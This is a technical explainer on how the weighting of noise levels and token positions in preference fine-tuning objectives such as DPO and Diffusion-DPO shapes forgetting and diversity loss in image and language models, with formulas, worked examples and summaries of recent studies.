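# How the weighting of training steps affects what preference fine-tuning erodes

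## What does it mean to weight training steps, and how is a lost ability measured?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training generative models, which produce images or text on request. Developers first pretrain a network on a very large collection of pictures or writing, which gives them the base model. They then adjust it towards outputs that people prefer, using either comparisons between pairs of outputs or a numerical reward that stands for people's preferences. The adjustment changes the same parameters that store what the network learned in pretraining, so it can damage abilities that developers didn't mean to change. For example, an image generator may start to give every portrait the same face, or a language model may get a date wrong that it used to get right.

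Both kinds of model learn from an objective that sums many small prediction problems, one per noise level for images and one per text position for language. Some of these problems influence the parameters more than others, sometimes because a researcher chose to weight them that way, but often because of how the objective is written. The question is how much this imbalance determines which pretrained features preference fine-tuning overwrites, and whether one could predict the damage from it.

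### One loss for noise levels and tokens

A diffusion model learns to clean up spoiled pictures. In training, the program takes a clean picture x, draws random Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mixes the two:

z = (1 − s) · x + s · ε

Here s is the share of noise. The picture is almost intact at low noise (s near 0), and almost nothing remains at high noise (s near 1). The network receives z and s and estimates the clean picture. The estimate that minimizes expected squared error is the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced z, which is a blur at high noise and close to the original picture at low noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and moves in small steps towards low noise, using the network's estimate to set the direction of each step.

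This mixing rule comes from flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion in which the network estimates a velocity, the direction from the noise to the picture. *Training Flow Matching* (Gagneux, Martin and colleagues, 2026) treats the two methods as equivalent when the noise is Gaussian. Step zero means a clean picture in some papers and pure noise in others, so "high noise" and "low noise" are less ambiguous than step numbers.

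A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate an answer, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The loss at position t is −log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens), where yₜ is the actual token at that position. The loss is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability shrinks.

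Both losses then take one form:

L = Σₜ w(t) · ℓ(t)

The index t runs over noise levels or token positions, ℓ(t) is the error at step t, and w(t) is the weight of that step. For images, noise levels form a continuum, so the sum is an average over randomly drawn levels. Ordinary language-model training sets w(t) = 1 at every position.

*Time dependent loss reweighting for flow matching and diffusion models* (Billera, Nordlinder and Murrell, 2025) proves for a broad family of such models that any weighting that is positive at practically every step does not change the ideal solution, because a network with no error at any step has no weighted error either. The weights matter in practice because real networks fall short of that ideal. A network uses one set of parameters for all the steps, so reducing the error at one step can increase it at another, and the weights determine how training balances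 the two. They probably matter even more in fine-tuning, because it usually stops well before the error reaches its minimum.

For images, a weighting can also hide in the choice of prediction target. The loss may compare the network's estimate with the clean picture, with the noise or with the velocity. Each of these follows from the others by the mixing rule, and Gagneux and colleagues use this to rewrite all three losses as errors in the clean picture. Each target then turns out to carry its own weight:

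| Target of the loss | Weight on the picture error | At 10% noise | At 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Velocity | 1/s² | 100 | 1.23 |
| Noise | (1 − s)²/s² | 81 | 0.012 |

A statement that a training objective "emphasises low noise" means little unless the unit of error is given. When the velocity loss is expressed as an error in the picture, an error of a given size counts 81 times as much at 10% noise as at 90%. The same loss can be expressed as an error in the noise, with weight 1/(1 − s)², and then 90% noise counts 81 times as much as 10%, although the training is unchanged. *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (Kingma and Gao, 2023) uses noise error, spread over the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. On that scale, the weight of the flow-matching loss falls steadily as the picture gets cleaner.

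### From preferences to an update

The simplest kind of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. It uses the same token loss as pretraining, with the same weight of 1, on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. For an image model, the equivalent is ordinary denoising on selected pictures.

Preference fine-tuning usually comes next. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices, which gives answer y to prompt x the score r(x, y). The fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability. The language model then writes answers, and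 reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that score well.

A reward model makes mistakes, and a language model that pursued the score alone would end up exploiting them. The objective therefore charges a price for moving away from a frozen copy, the reference model. Write p for the model in training and q for the reference model:

maximise the average of r(x, y), minus β · KL(p ‖ q)

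The KL divergence is the average of log(p(y|x)/q(y|x)) over answers drawn from p. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge, and β sets the weight of the penalty. In practice, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score is given once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty is applied to each token. The reference is often the model after SFT rather than the base model, in which case the penalty does nothing to restore abilities that SFT has already removed.

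This objective has an exact optimum:

p\*(y|x) = q(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β), and Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability. A small β magnifies small differences in reward, which sharpens the distribution.

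Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(p\*(y|x)/q(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. Put into the Bradley–Terry model, the difference yields a loss for each pair of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

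L(DPO) = −log σ( β log(p(y⁺|x)/q(y⁺|x)) − β log(p(y⁻|x)/q(y⁻|x)) )

Training averages this over all the pairs. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so each half of the bracket is a sum of one log-ratio per token. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* that each log-ratio has a weight of 1.

The gradient of the DPO loss has the form Σ w(t) · ℓ(t), although the loss itself does not, since σ encloses the whole sum. The update pushes up the log-probability of each token in y⁺ and pushes down that of each token in y⁻, with all these pushes multiplied by one common factor. This factor is close to β for a pair that the model ranks badly wrong and close to zero for a pair that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. Pairs are therefore weighted unequally, even when the tokens within a pair have equal weights.

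Diffusion-DPO, the image version of the method, avoids computing the probability of a whole picture, which is impractical. As Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, the program picks one noise level at random and measures how far the model's denoising error falls below the reference model's. This difference serves as the reward and is computed for both the preferred and the rejected picture. Noise levels therefore take the place of token positions.

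### Four ways for a step to gain influence

The plainest is an explicit loss weight. Someone doubles w(t), and the gradient from that step doubles.

Billera and colleagues show that weighting the loss has the same effect on average, up to a constant factor, as changing how often training draws each step. A noise level drawn in a fifth of the updates with weight 1 contributes as much as it would in a tenth of them with weight 2. Because the contribution depends on the product of frequency and weight, *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) warns against calling one weighting superior without controlling for the sampling. However, if the program divides each loss by how often it draws that step, as in a formula that Kingma and Gao give, the extra draws only make the gradient estimate less noisy.

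A third method leaves the reward unchanged and loosens the KL penalty at one step. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) gives each token position its own β(t) in the penalty. The optimum at a position is then proportional to the reference probability times exp(r(t)/β(t)), where r(t) is the reward at that position, so a smaller β(t) lets the model move further there. For text, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) shrinks the penalty on tokens where the old model was unsure of its prediction. For flow models, *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (Beyler and Bach, 2026) varies the penalty for leaving the base model's path. Setting it high at high noise and low at low noise protects the picture's coarse features while leaving the details free to change.

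A larger weight on the loss means more change at a training step, but a larger weight on the penalty means less. The two effects are hard to separate in DPO. Huang and colleagues note that a token weight placed inside σ scales both that token's share of the reward and its share of the penalty. In Diffusion-DPO, the weight of a noise level multiplies β, with a similar result. A larger weight makes the gradient stronger at the start, but the model also has to move less before the loss on the pair levels off and the gradient fades.

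The form of the penalty can also affect how tokens are weighted. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares a KL penalty on the whole answer with one that treats each token separately. In the gradient of the whole-answer penalty, each token's term includes its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, so in a 200-token answer the first token's term sums 200 log-ratios and the last token's includes only its own. With the token-by-token penalty, each token's term depends only on the divergence at that position.

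Finally, a step may have a larger gradient even if its assigned weight is the same. For example, two tokens might each have a weight of 1, while the model gives one a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's own score (the number that the network turns into a probability) has size one minus that probability. That is 0.01 for the expected token and 0.99 for the surprising one, so the surprising token's gradient is 99 times as large.

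Explicit weighting is a deliberate imbalance between steps. Implicit weighting is unequal influence that nobody set, and it arises from the prediction target, the sampling of steps or the size of the gradients. An objective with w(t) = 1 throughout can still have very uneven implicit weighting.

### Forgetting, and what averages hide

Forgetting means a measured drop, after fine-tuning, in something the model could do before. Comparing the model's average test score before and after fine-tuning can miss forgetting completely.

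Suppose a test has ten questions with four options each, and the base model and the fine-tuned model each answer seven correctly. The fine-tuned model solves three algebra problems that the base model failed, but it misses three questions that the base model got right: the melting point of lead, the author of a novel and the dose at which a common painkiller becomes dangerous. Solving the algebra problems doesn't help someone who needs the dose. Accuracy is still 70%, so it doesn't show that the model has lost three of the seven things it could do.

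*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers question by question. It records the share of questions that go from right to wrong and, separately, the share that go from wrong to right. In the invented test, both are 30%. It also subtracts the changes expected by chance. At 70% accuracy with four options, its formula attributes 10% of all answers to lucky guesses. After fine-tuning the model is wrong 30% of the time, so about 3% of all questions should flip from right to wrong by chance, and the corrected forgetting is 27%. The correction assumes that a model that lacks the answer guesses evenly among the options, and guesses afresh each time. A model that tends to pick the first option, both before and after fine-tuning, would break both assumptions, and the correction would subtract too much.

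A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the relevant knowledge. The ability could be suppressed, meaning that it is still represented in the model but no longer shows in its answers, or it could be erased. Harmon and colleagues note that their own measure may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has. Distinguishing suppression from erasure requires a further test, such as trying a different prompt, examining the network's internal activity, or briefly retraining the model to see how fast the ability returns.

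Diversity collapse is another kind of loss, in which a model's outputs for the same prompt become less varied. This can happen without the model forgetting any facts, as when it still answers every question correctly but words each answer the same way every time. Losing variety is not always bad, since some of it may have consisted of mistakes. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, therefore measure variety among all the answers and again among only the correct ones.

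### Measures of accuracy and variety

Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly.

One common measure of variety in texts is the average distance between the embeddings of several answers to one prompt, where embeddings are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced a measure of the same name, which turns the similarities among n answers into an effective number of distinct answers, from 1 if all are identical to n if all are completely different. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, after the matrix is divided by n. For example, four answers that form two pairs of duplicates, with nothing in common between the pairs, score 2.

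For images, the Inception Score runs a classifier over many generated pictures and rises when the classifier is confident about each picture and the labels spread over many classes. The score ranges from 1 to 1,000 (Barratt and Sharma, 2018, *A Note on the Inception Score*). It mixes sharpness with variety, so a generator with only one clear picture for each class could reach the top. LPIPS (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*) measures the distance between two images using a neural network's internal features, calibrated on human judgements of similarity. Averaged over pairs of pictures made from the same prompt, it measures variety. Zhang and colleagues collected the human judgements on patches of 64 by 64 pixels to focus on lower-level similarity, so LPIPS may respond more to texture and local form than to what a picture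 shows.

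## What does research on forgetting predict when the weights change?

Billera and colleagues proved that any positive weighting of the noise levels in a training loss leaves the ideal solution unchanged. The same argument applies to weighting positions in a text, because the right probabilities minimise every term of the loss at once. If the weights don't change the ideal solution, it is hard to see how they could affect what a model forgets.

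The argument applies to weights that depend on the position or the preceding text, but a weight that depends on which token comes next changes the optimum. If two continuations are equally common and one has three times the weight of the other, the best predictions become 75% and 25%.

### Same optimum, different damage

Part of the answer is that real networks have limited capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on Spanish while penalising changes in their predictions on older text. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter in pretraining learned Spanish without getting worse at English. A model that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter was close to the limit of what it could store, and it got worse at English as it learned Spanish.

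Training also stops early, and many settings of the parameters fit the new data equally well. In another experiment, Marek and colleagues trained copies of a small model until all of them reached the same loss on Spanish. The copies with a lower learning rate had forgotten less English, although they needed many more updates. So forgetting depends on the path the parameters take during training as well as on how well the model ends up fitting the new data, and loss weights change that path.

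Even reaching the optimum would not protect old knowledge. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of two distributions, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and lets SFT adjust the share of each. When the data come only from the new task, the loss keeps falling until the old knowledge has a share of zero, even though the mixture could represent both perfectly. A positive weight on this loss changes how fast training approaches the minimum, but not where the minimum is.

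Weights on the KL penalty change the optimum itself. Take a token position with two options: A has a reference probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0, and B has a reference probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1. The optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the weight on the penalty, and rescales. B's optimal probability is 23% when β = 1 and 86% when β = 0.25, and more training doesn't close this gap. By contrast, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Timestep Weighting* that reweighting the loss across noise levels does not change the target distribution, as long as the reward, its strength and the starting distribution stay fixed.

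### Interference between steps

To see what a loss weight does along the way, let L be the loss on some ability worth keeping, such as recalling drug doses. Its gradient g is the direction in parameter space in which L rises fastest. Let g(t) be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at step t, meaning one noise level or one token position. An update of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η Σ w(t) g(t). For a small move, the change in L is the inner product of g with that move:

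ΔL ≈ −η Σₜ w(t) · ⟨g, g(t)⟩

Ma and colleagues use this formula to study how training at one noise level affects the others. Learning at step t also lowers the retained loss when the inner product is positive, but raises it (forgetting) when the inner product is negative.

Suppose there are only two steps, with inner products −0.2 and +0.1. If both have a weight of 1, the sum is −0.1 and the retained loss rises by 0.1η. If the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, the sum is −0.1 + 0.15 = 0.05 and the retained loss falls by 0.05η. The data and the total weight are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the weight is split between the steps. With weights of 2/3 and 4/3, the retained loss does not change.

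A second ability might have the same inner products in reverse order, +0.1 and −0.2. Its loss also rises by 0.1η under equal weights, but by 0.25η under weights of 0.5 and 1.5. The new weighting therefore protects the first ability but erodes the second more than equal weights would.

The formula alone predicts very little, because the result depends on inner products that can't be worked out from the weights. Computing them requires examples of the ability in question, so developers have to decide in advance which abilities to protect. The gradients also change as the model learns. Ma and colleagues found that agreement between noise levels changed during training, so a weighting that helps at first may do harm later. Most developers also use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so doubling a weight does not simply double its effect.

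An older approach made do with a single measurement. In 2017 Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation, in which one estimates, after the old task, how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter. Training on the new task then carries an extra penalty:

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θᵢ\* is the old value of parameter i, Fᵢ is its sensitivity (its Fisher information) and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps parameters that matter for the old task close to their old values and leaves the others free to change. The method weights parameters, not training steps. Estimating Fᵢ requires data from the old task, which people who fine-tune someone else's model rarely have. For small changes, the penalty approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions on the old data. Later researchers have measured KL divergence directly.

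### One number for forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned language model, on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. For each task, they compared SFT with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They varied the settings over dozens of runs and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly intact, while SFT damaged them substantially.

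The study's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers rather than preferred ones. Its closest test of preference fine-tuning is SimPO, a loss on pairs of answers that resembles DPO but has no reference model. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SimPO on the chemistry questions, pairing correct answers with another model's wrong ones, the model forgot roughly as much as it did under SFT. Reinforcement learning on only the model's correct samples preserved old abilities about as well as the version that also used wrong ones. The difference in forgetting therefore seems to come from training on the model's own current answers. DPO may therefore cause forgetting too, because developers often run it on a fixed set of answers collected in advance.

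Across all these methods, forgetting followed one number:

KL(p₀ ‖ p), averaged over prompts from the new task

Here p₀ is the model before this round of fine-tuning and p is the model after it. The penalty in preference training reverses their order.

The main evidence comes from a toy task, because hundreds of language-model runs would cost too much. A three-layer network first learned to classify 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothes. It then trained on the digits alone, with any label of the right parity counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all equally good answers for a picture of a 4. Many different solutions are perfect on this task, and some are further from the starting network than others. Across about 500 runs per method, counting intermediate checkpoints, a quadratic curve in KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting on the clothes.

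| Predictor of forgetting in the toy task | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(p₀ ‖ p) | 0.96 |
| KL(p ‖ p₀) | 0.93 |
| Change in parameters, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (squared distance) | 0.55 |
| Change in parameters (sum of absolute differences) | 0.34 |

The fit was looser in the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attributed this to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

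Even with a good fit, KL could accompany forgetting without causing it. So the researchers worked out, for every picture, which labelling is closest to the starting network's among those that are always correct. This oracle removes the wrong labels and rescales the rest. If the network gave a picture of a 4 the label 4 with probability 0.6, the label 2 with probability 0.2 and the wrong, odd labels the remaining 0.2, the targets become 0.75 for 4 and 0.25 for 2. SFT on the oracle's labels led to less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, and gave the best trade-off of any method. For the toy task, this is strong evidence that forgetting depends on the distance travelled rather than the choice of algorithm. The researchers did not run this test on the language models, where one can't list all the correct answers to a question.

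Shenfeld and colleagues also found a link between KL and interference in the toy task. At each update, they compared the direction the parameters moved with the gradient of the loss on clothes. The updates that changed the digit predictions most, measured in KL, were also the most closely aligned with the direction that increases the loss on clothes.

If the law held everywhere, a token weighting would affect forgetting only through the total KL divergence it produces, because the KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens. Two weightings that reach the same accuracy with the same total KL should then cause the same amount of forgetting, wherever in the answer the changes fall.

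### How well the law has held up

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. They also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT. But the correlation between KL and forgetting across all models, methods and tasks was only 0.52, so a linear fit accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

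Some of their results do not fit the law. The first two columns of figures below both show results for SFT, one on the model's own correct answers and the other on answers from a much larger model. Each cell gives the KL from the starting model, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, own answers | SFT, larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
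|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

In each row, the kind of SFT with the larger KL caused less forgetting. The same was true, by a small margin, for Llama on Countdown, so the pattern holds in four of the six combinations that Chen and colleagues list. Comparisons between tasks are even more surprising. Reinforcement learning on Countdown produced a KL more than ten times as large as SFT on Qwen's own MMLU answers did, yet Qwen lost 0.9 points after the reinforcement learning and 14 after the SFT.

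Some of this may be an artefact of how KL was measured. KL over a whole answer grows with the answer's length, which would make tasks hard to compare, and each estimate comes from only 100 examples. These problems might explain the odd comparisons between tasks, but they are a less convincing explanation for reversals within one task. The law still holds coarsely, in that reinforcement learning has both a much smaller KL and much less forgetting than SFT. But among models that have all moved a long way, KL is a poor predictor of which one forgot more.

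In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues trained with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one, and the trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar except for the Llama models on IFEval. If removing the penalty changes so little, redistributing it over tokens would probably also change little, at least when the reward is for correct answers. The penalty could matter more with a learned preference reward, which a model can exploit by drifting into odd text.

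Two more tests give mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares several ways of teaching new facts to models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. KL had a moderate positive correlation with forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on a set of biomedical questions. Neither result is firm, because there were only six data points for each model and task. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the parameters and moves towards those that score well. With evolution strategies, accuracy on an old task fell as KL rose during training, but with reinforcement learning it stayed stable over a wide range of KL. Meanwhile, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the law, for models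 with equal success on the new task, to derive how much extra forgetting a mismatched teacher causes.

A proof exists for a related claim, and it shows where the law is exposed. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the drop in an old task's score by the KL divergence measured on prompts from the old task. For a score between 0 and 1, the inequality behind the proof gives

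drop ≤ √(KL/2)

so an average divergence of 0.02 per prompt can cost at most 10 percentage points. The law in *RL's Razor* uses prompts from the new task instead, which is convenient because developers have those prompts. But no inequality connects the two. A model can change a great deal on Countdown puzzles and hardly at all on history questions, or the reverse, depending on which parameters the two share. That is the problem of the unknown inner products again.

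### Which abilities disappear

Even a perfect law of this kind would predict only how much a model forgets in total. Two fine-tuned models could each have a KL of 2 from their common starting point, even though one changed mainly in how it opens its answers and the other changed a little at every token. The total doesn't distinguish between them or show whether the lost answers concerned chemistry or film.

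Harmon and colleagues give an idea of how uneven the losses are. They applied their question-by-question count to almost 30 pairs of models, before and after a stage of training, on 12 public benchmarks. The figures below, corrected for lucky guesses, compare two base models with their released instruction-tuned versions.

| Category | Qwen2.5 7B: lost | Qwen2.5 7B: gained | Llama 3.1 8B: lost | Llama 3.1 8B: gained |
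|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 8.2% | 11.0% | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Maths | 4.2% | 19.0% | 7.3% | 19.3% |
| Science and technology | 5.4% | 11.9% | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| Knowledge | 15.0% | 7.5% | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Culture | 16.5% | 5.2% | 25.3% | 3.9% |

Llama's gains and losses almost cancel, but the model went from right to wrong on about a ninth of all questions and a quarter of the culture questions. Culture is a small category, made up of questions about sport and film recommendations. Each pair of models has only one overall KL value, which can't show how losses vary between categories. In Qwen, they differ by a factor of four between maths and culture.

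These releases combine SFT with preference training, so the counts can't be attributed to either stage alone. The counts also mix lost knowledge with lost habits. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained further to reason about code put their answers inside Python programs or gave a number where the test required a letter. One such model, with 7 billion parameters, went from right to wrong on 17.7% of questions, and an unknown share of those changes is due to formatting. The counts also don't separate fast suppression from slow drift in what the model stores.

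### Tokens with no weight at all

In one case the training data do allow a prediction before training starts. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, a paper from October 2026, looked for the place in a language model where forgetting happens. They continued the training of pretrained models on Korean text and froze one group of parameters at a time. In five of six settings, between 31% and 51% of the forgetting disappeared when they froze the output embeddings with the smallest gradients, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing an equal number of parameters in the body of the network removed 12% at most. (In the sixth setting, the smallest model collapsed at its usual learning rate.)

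Each token has an output embedding, a list of numbers that the network compares with its internal state h to score that token as the next one. The gradient of the loss with respect to token k's embedding is (pₖ − 1)·h if k is the actual next token and pₖ·h if it is not, where pₖ is the probability the model gave it. An update therefore pulls the actual token's embedding towards h and pushes all the others slightly away. Tokens that occur occasionally in the new data are pulled as well as pushed, but tokens that never occur are only pushed, so their scores fall.

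Such a token is never the target in any term of the loss, so in effect it has no positive weight. The result about unchanged optima therefore doesn't apply to it, and the best prediction for the new text gives it zero probability.

These pushes are tiny and would hardly matter under plain gradient descent, but Adam makes them large. It divides the average recent gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸. For a constant gradient of 10⁻⁷, the ratio is 10⁻⁷/(10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸), or 91% of a full-sized step. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the same gradient produces about 0.1% of a full step. Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer alone, which removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings. Editing the damaged embeddings after training recovered less than 5%.

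The prediction requires only counting the positions in a sample of old text where the next token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For a model with 410 million parameters, the share of such positions was 34% with maths as the new data, 56% with code and 63% with Korean. Forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on old text, was 0.043, 0.080 and 0.657 respectively. Two other models gave the same ranking. The share doesn't predict how much a model forgets, since forgetting was about eight times greater with Korean than with code, although the share was only 7 percentage points higher. It is also a poor way to compare forgetting across models.

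It is doubtful how far this carries over to preference fine-tuning. Han and colleagues studied continued pretraining and instruction tuning, and the effect depends on data that omit much of the old vocabulary. When they fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of ordinary English instructions, freezing the output embeddings removed between 0.3% and 12% of the forgetting, while freezing the MLPs (the layers between the attention layers) removed 28% to 45%. Preference data in the model's main language are probably more like Alpaca than like Korean data. DPO should also weaken the mechanism, because the gradient for the rejected answer has the opposite sign. It pushes an absent token down at the positions of the chosen answer and up at those of the rejected one, and Adam damps gradients that keep changing sign.

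### Putting weight back on old data

If old material is lost because it has no weight in the new objective, the obvious remedy is replay, which gives it weight by mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning. In the interference formula, replay with weight v adds the gradient g to the update, which contributes −ηv‖g‖² to the change in the retained loss. If the replayed data exercise the ability one wants to keep, this term can't be positive, so it is the only term whose sign is known in advance.

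Marek and colleagues tested replay on a model of 205 million parameters, which they pretrained on 30 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of maths. A KL penalty that kept the model's predictions on pretraining text close to the original ones removed almost all the forgetting. It worked about as well on replay text that the model had written itself, so the method can be used without the pretraining data, which developers rarely publish. The proven bound applies when the fine-tuned model is compared with the original on old text, as in replay, whereas the usual penalty in preference training compares them on prompts from the new data.

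The effect of replay also depends on the form of the loss. In another test, Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Llama's pretraining data were not public, so they used another model's data instead. The KL penalty on this text almost eliminated forgetting, but ordinary next-token training on it caused more forgetting than no replay. They suspect that next-token training taught the model another new distribution instead of preserving its old predictions.

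Small amounts of replay can reduce forgetting. In the Korean experiments of Han and colleagues, 1% replay cut a Qwen model's forgetting by 28%, and by 80% when combined with the larger ε. Replay can also help a model learn the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that small models needed up to 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss without replay. With 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay raised success at web navigation by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. The benefit was largest when the pretraining data had contained little of the target material. All these results come from SFT or continued pretraining. Replay may help less in preference training on a model's own answers, which causes less forgetting to begin with.

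## Which noise levels do image preference objectives emphasise, and what does each one change?

Predicting what a weighting of noise levels will erode requires knowing what an image model does at each level. The usual account is that the model determines layout and content at high noise, and texture and detail at low noise.

### Broad shapes first, detail last

Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, derive this order from the statistics of photographs. Any picture is a sum of patterns of different spatial frequency. Low frequencies are broad patterns, such as a light sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are fine ones, such as fur. In natural images, power falls with frequency k roughly as 1/kᵃ, where a is positive, while Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency. If s is the share of noise in the mixture, the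 signal-to-noise ratio at frequency k is

SNR(k) = ((1 − s)/s)² · 1/kᵃ

With a = 2 and k in units where signal and noise are equally strong at k = 1 when s = 0.5, the signal outweighs the noise only below k = 1/9 at 90% noise. At 10% noise, it does up to k = 9, so the finest visible pattern is 81 times finer than at 90%. At high noise, the network can estimate only broad shapes, because its input shows nothing finer. At low noise, the input already shows those shapes, and the network has the detail left to estimate.

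Two experiments measured how much each step affects the finished picture, but both used a single overall score that does not separate layout from texture. The score came from PickScore, a network trained to predict which of two pictures people prefer. In *TempFlow-GRPO*, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) generated 24 pictures for each of 200 prompts, adding randomness at only one step. The final scores varied most when the randomness came in the first three steps, at high noise, and hardly at all when it came near the end. However, their sampler adds more randomness at high noise, which accounts for some of the difference.

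Savani and colleagues estimated the clean picture from each intermediate state and scored the estimate. On 256 prompts, the average change in score between steps was largest at high noise and shrank towards the end. Some of the early change may come from the estimates getting sharper, because reward models learn from clean pictures and may score blurred ones badly.

The order also depends on how the model generates images. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) tracked the LPIPS distance between intermediate and final pictures in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. An ordinary model's intermediate pictures approached the final one gradually, while those from a version trained to generate in a few steps were close to it almost from the start.

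### What the prediction target does to the weights

The hidden weights of the three prediction targets depend on the unit of error. Ma and colleagues use errors in the velocity, u = x − ε. The mixing rule z = (1 − s)·x + s·ε gives

x = z + s·u and ε = z − (1 − s)·u

Because the noisy picture z is known exactly, an error in the velocity produces an error s times as large in the clean picture and (1 − s) times as large in the noise. The losses use squared errors, so these factors become s² and (1 − s)².

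| Target of the loss | Weight on the velocity error | At 10% noise | At 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | s² | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Velocity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise | (1 − s)² | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Ma and colleagues count time from t = 0 for noise to t = 1 for data, so their weights are (1 − t)² for predicting the clean picture and t² for predicting the noise. In this example, predicting the clean picture gives the higher noise level 81 times the weight of the lower one, relative to the velocity loss, and predicting the noise does the reverse.

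Among recent methods for training flow models on a reward, Ma and colleagues list one that uses the noise (FPO), one that uses the velocity (FPO++) and one that uses the clean picture (V-GRPO). Switching from the noise to the clean picture multiplies the weight of 90% noise relative to 10% noise by 81 × 81, or 6,561. FPO's developers had reported that image quality deteriorated during fine-tuning. In their own experiments, Ma and colleagues greatly reduced this kind of deterioration for several rewards by replacing the velocity weights with those of the clean picture.

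The conversion assumes that the network's velocity, noise and picture estimates can each be calculated from the others. Patel and colleagues prove an equivalent conversion for older diffusion models, but show that it can fail for models distilled to generate in a few steps. Some of these models output a blend of the noisy input and the estimated picture, so a smaller noise error doesn't guarantee a better picture.

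### The constant in Diffusion-DPO

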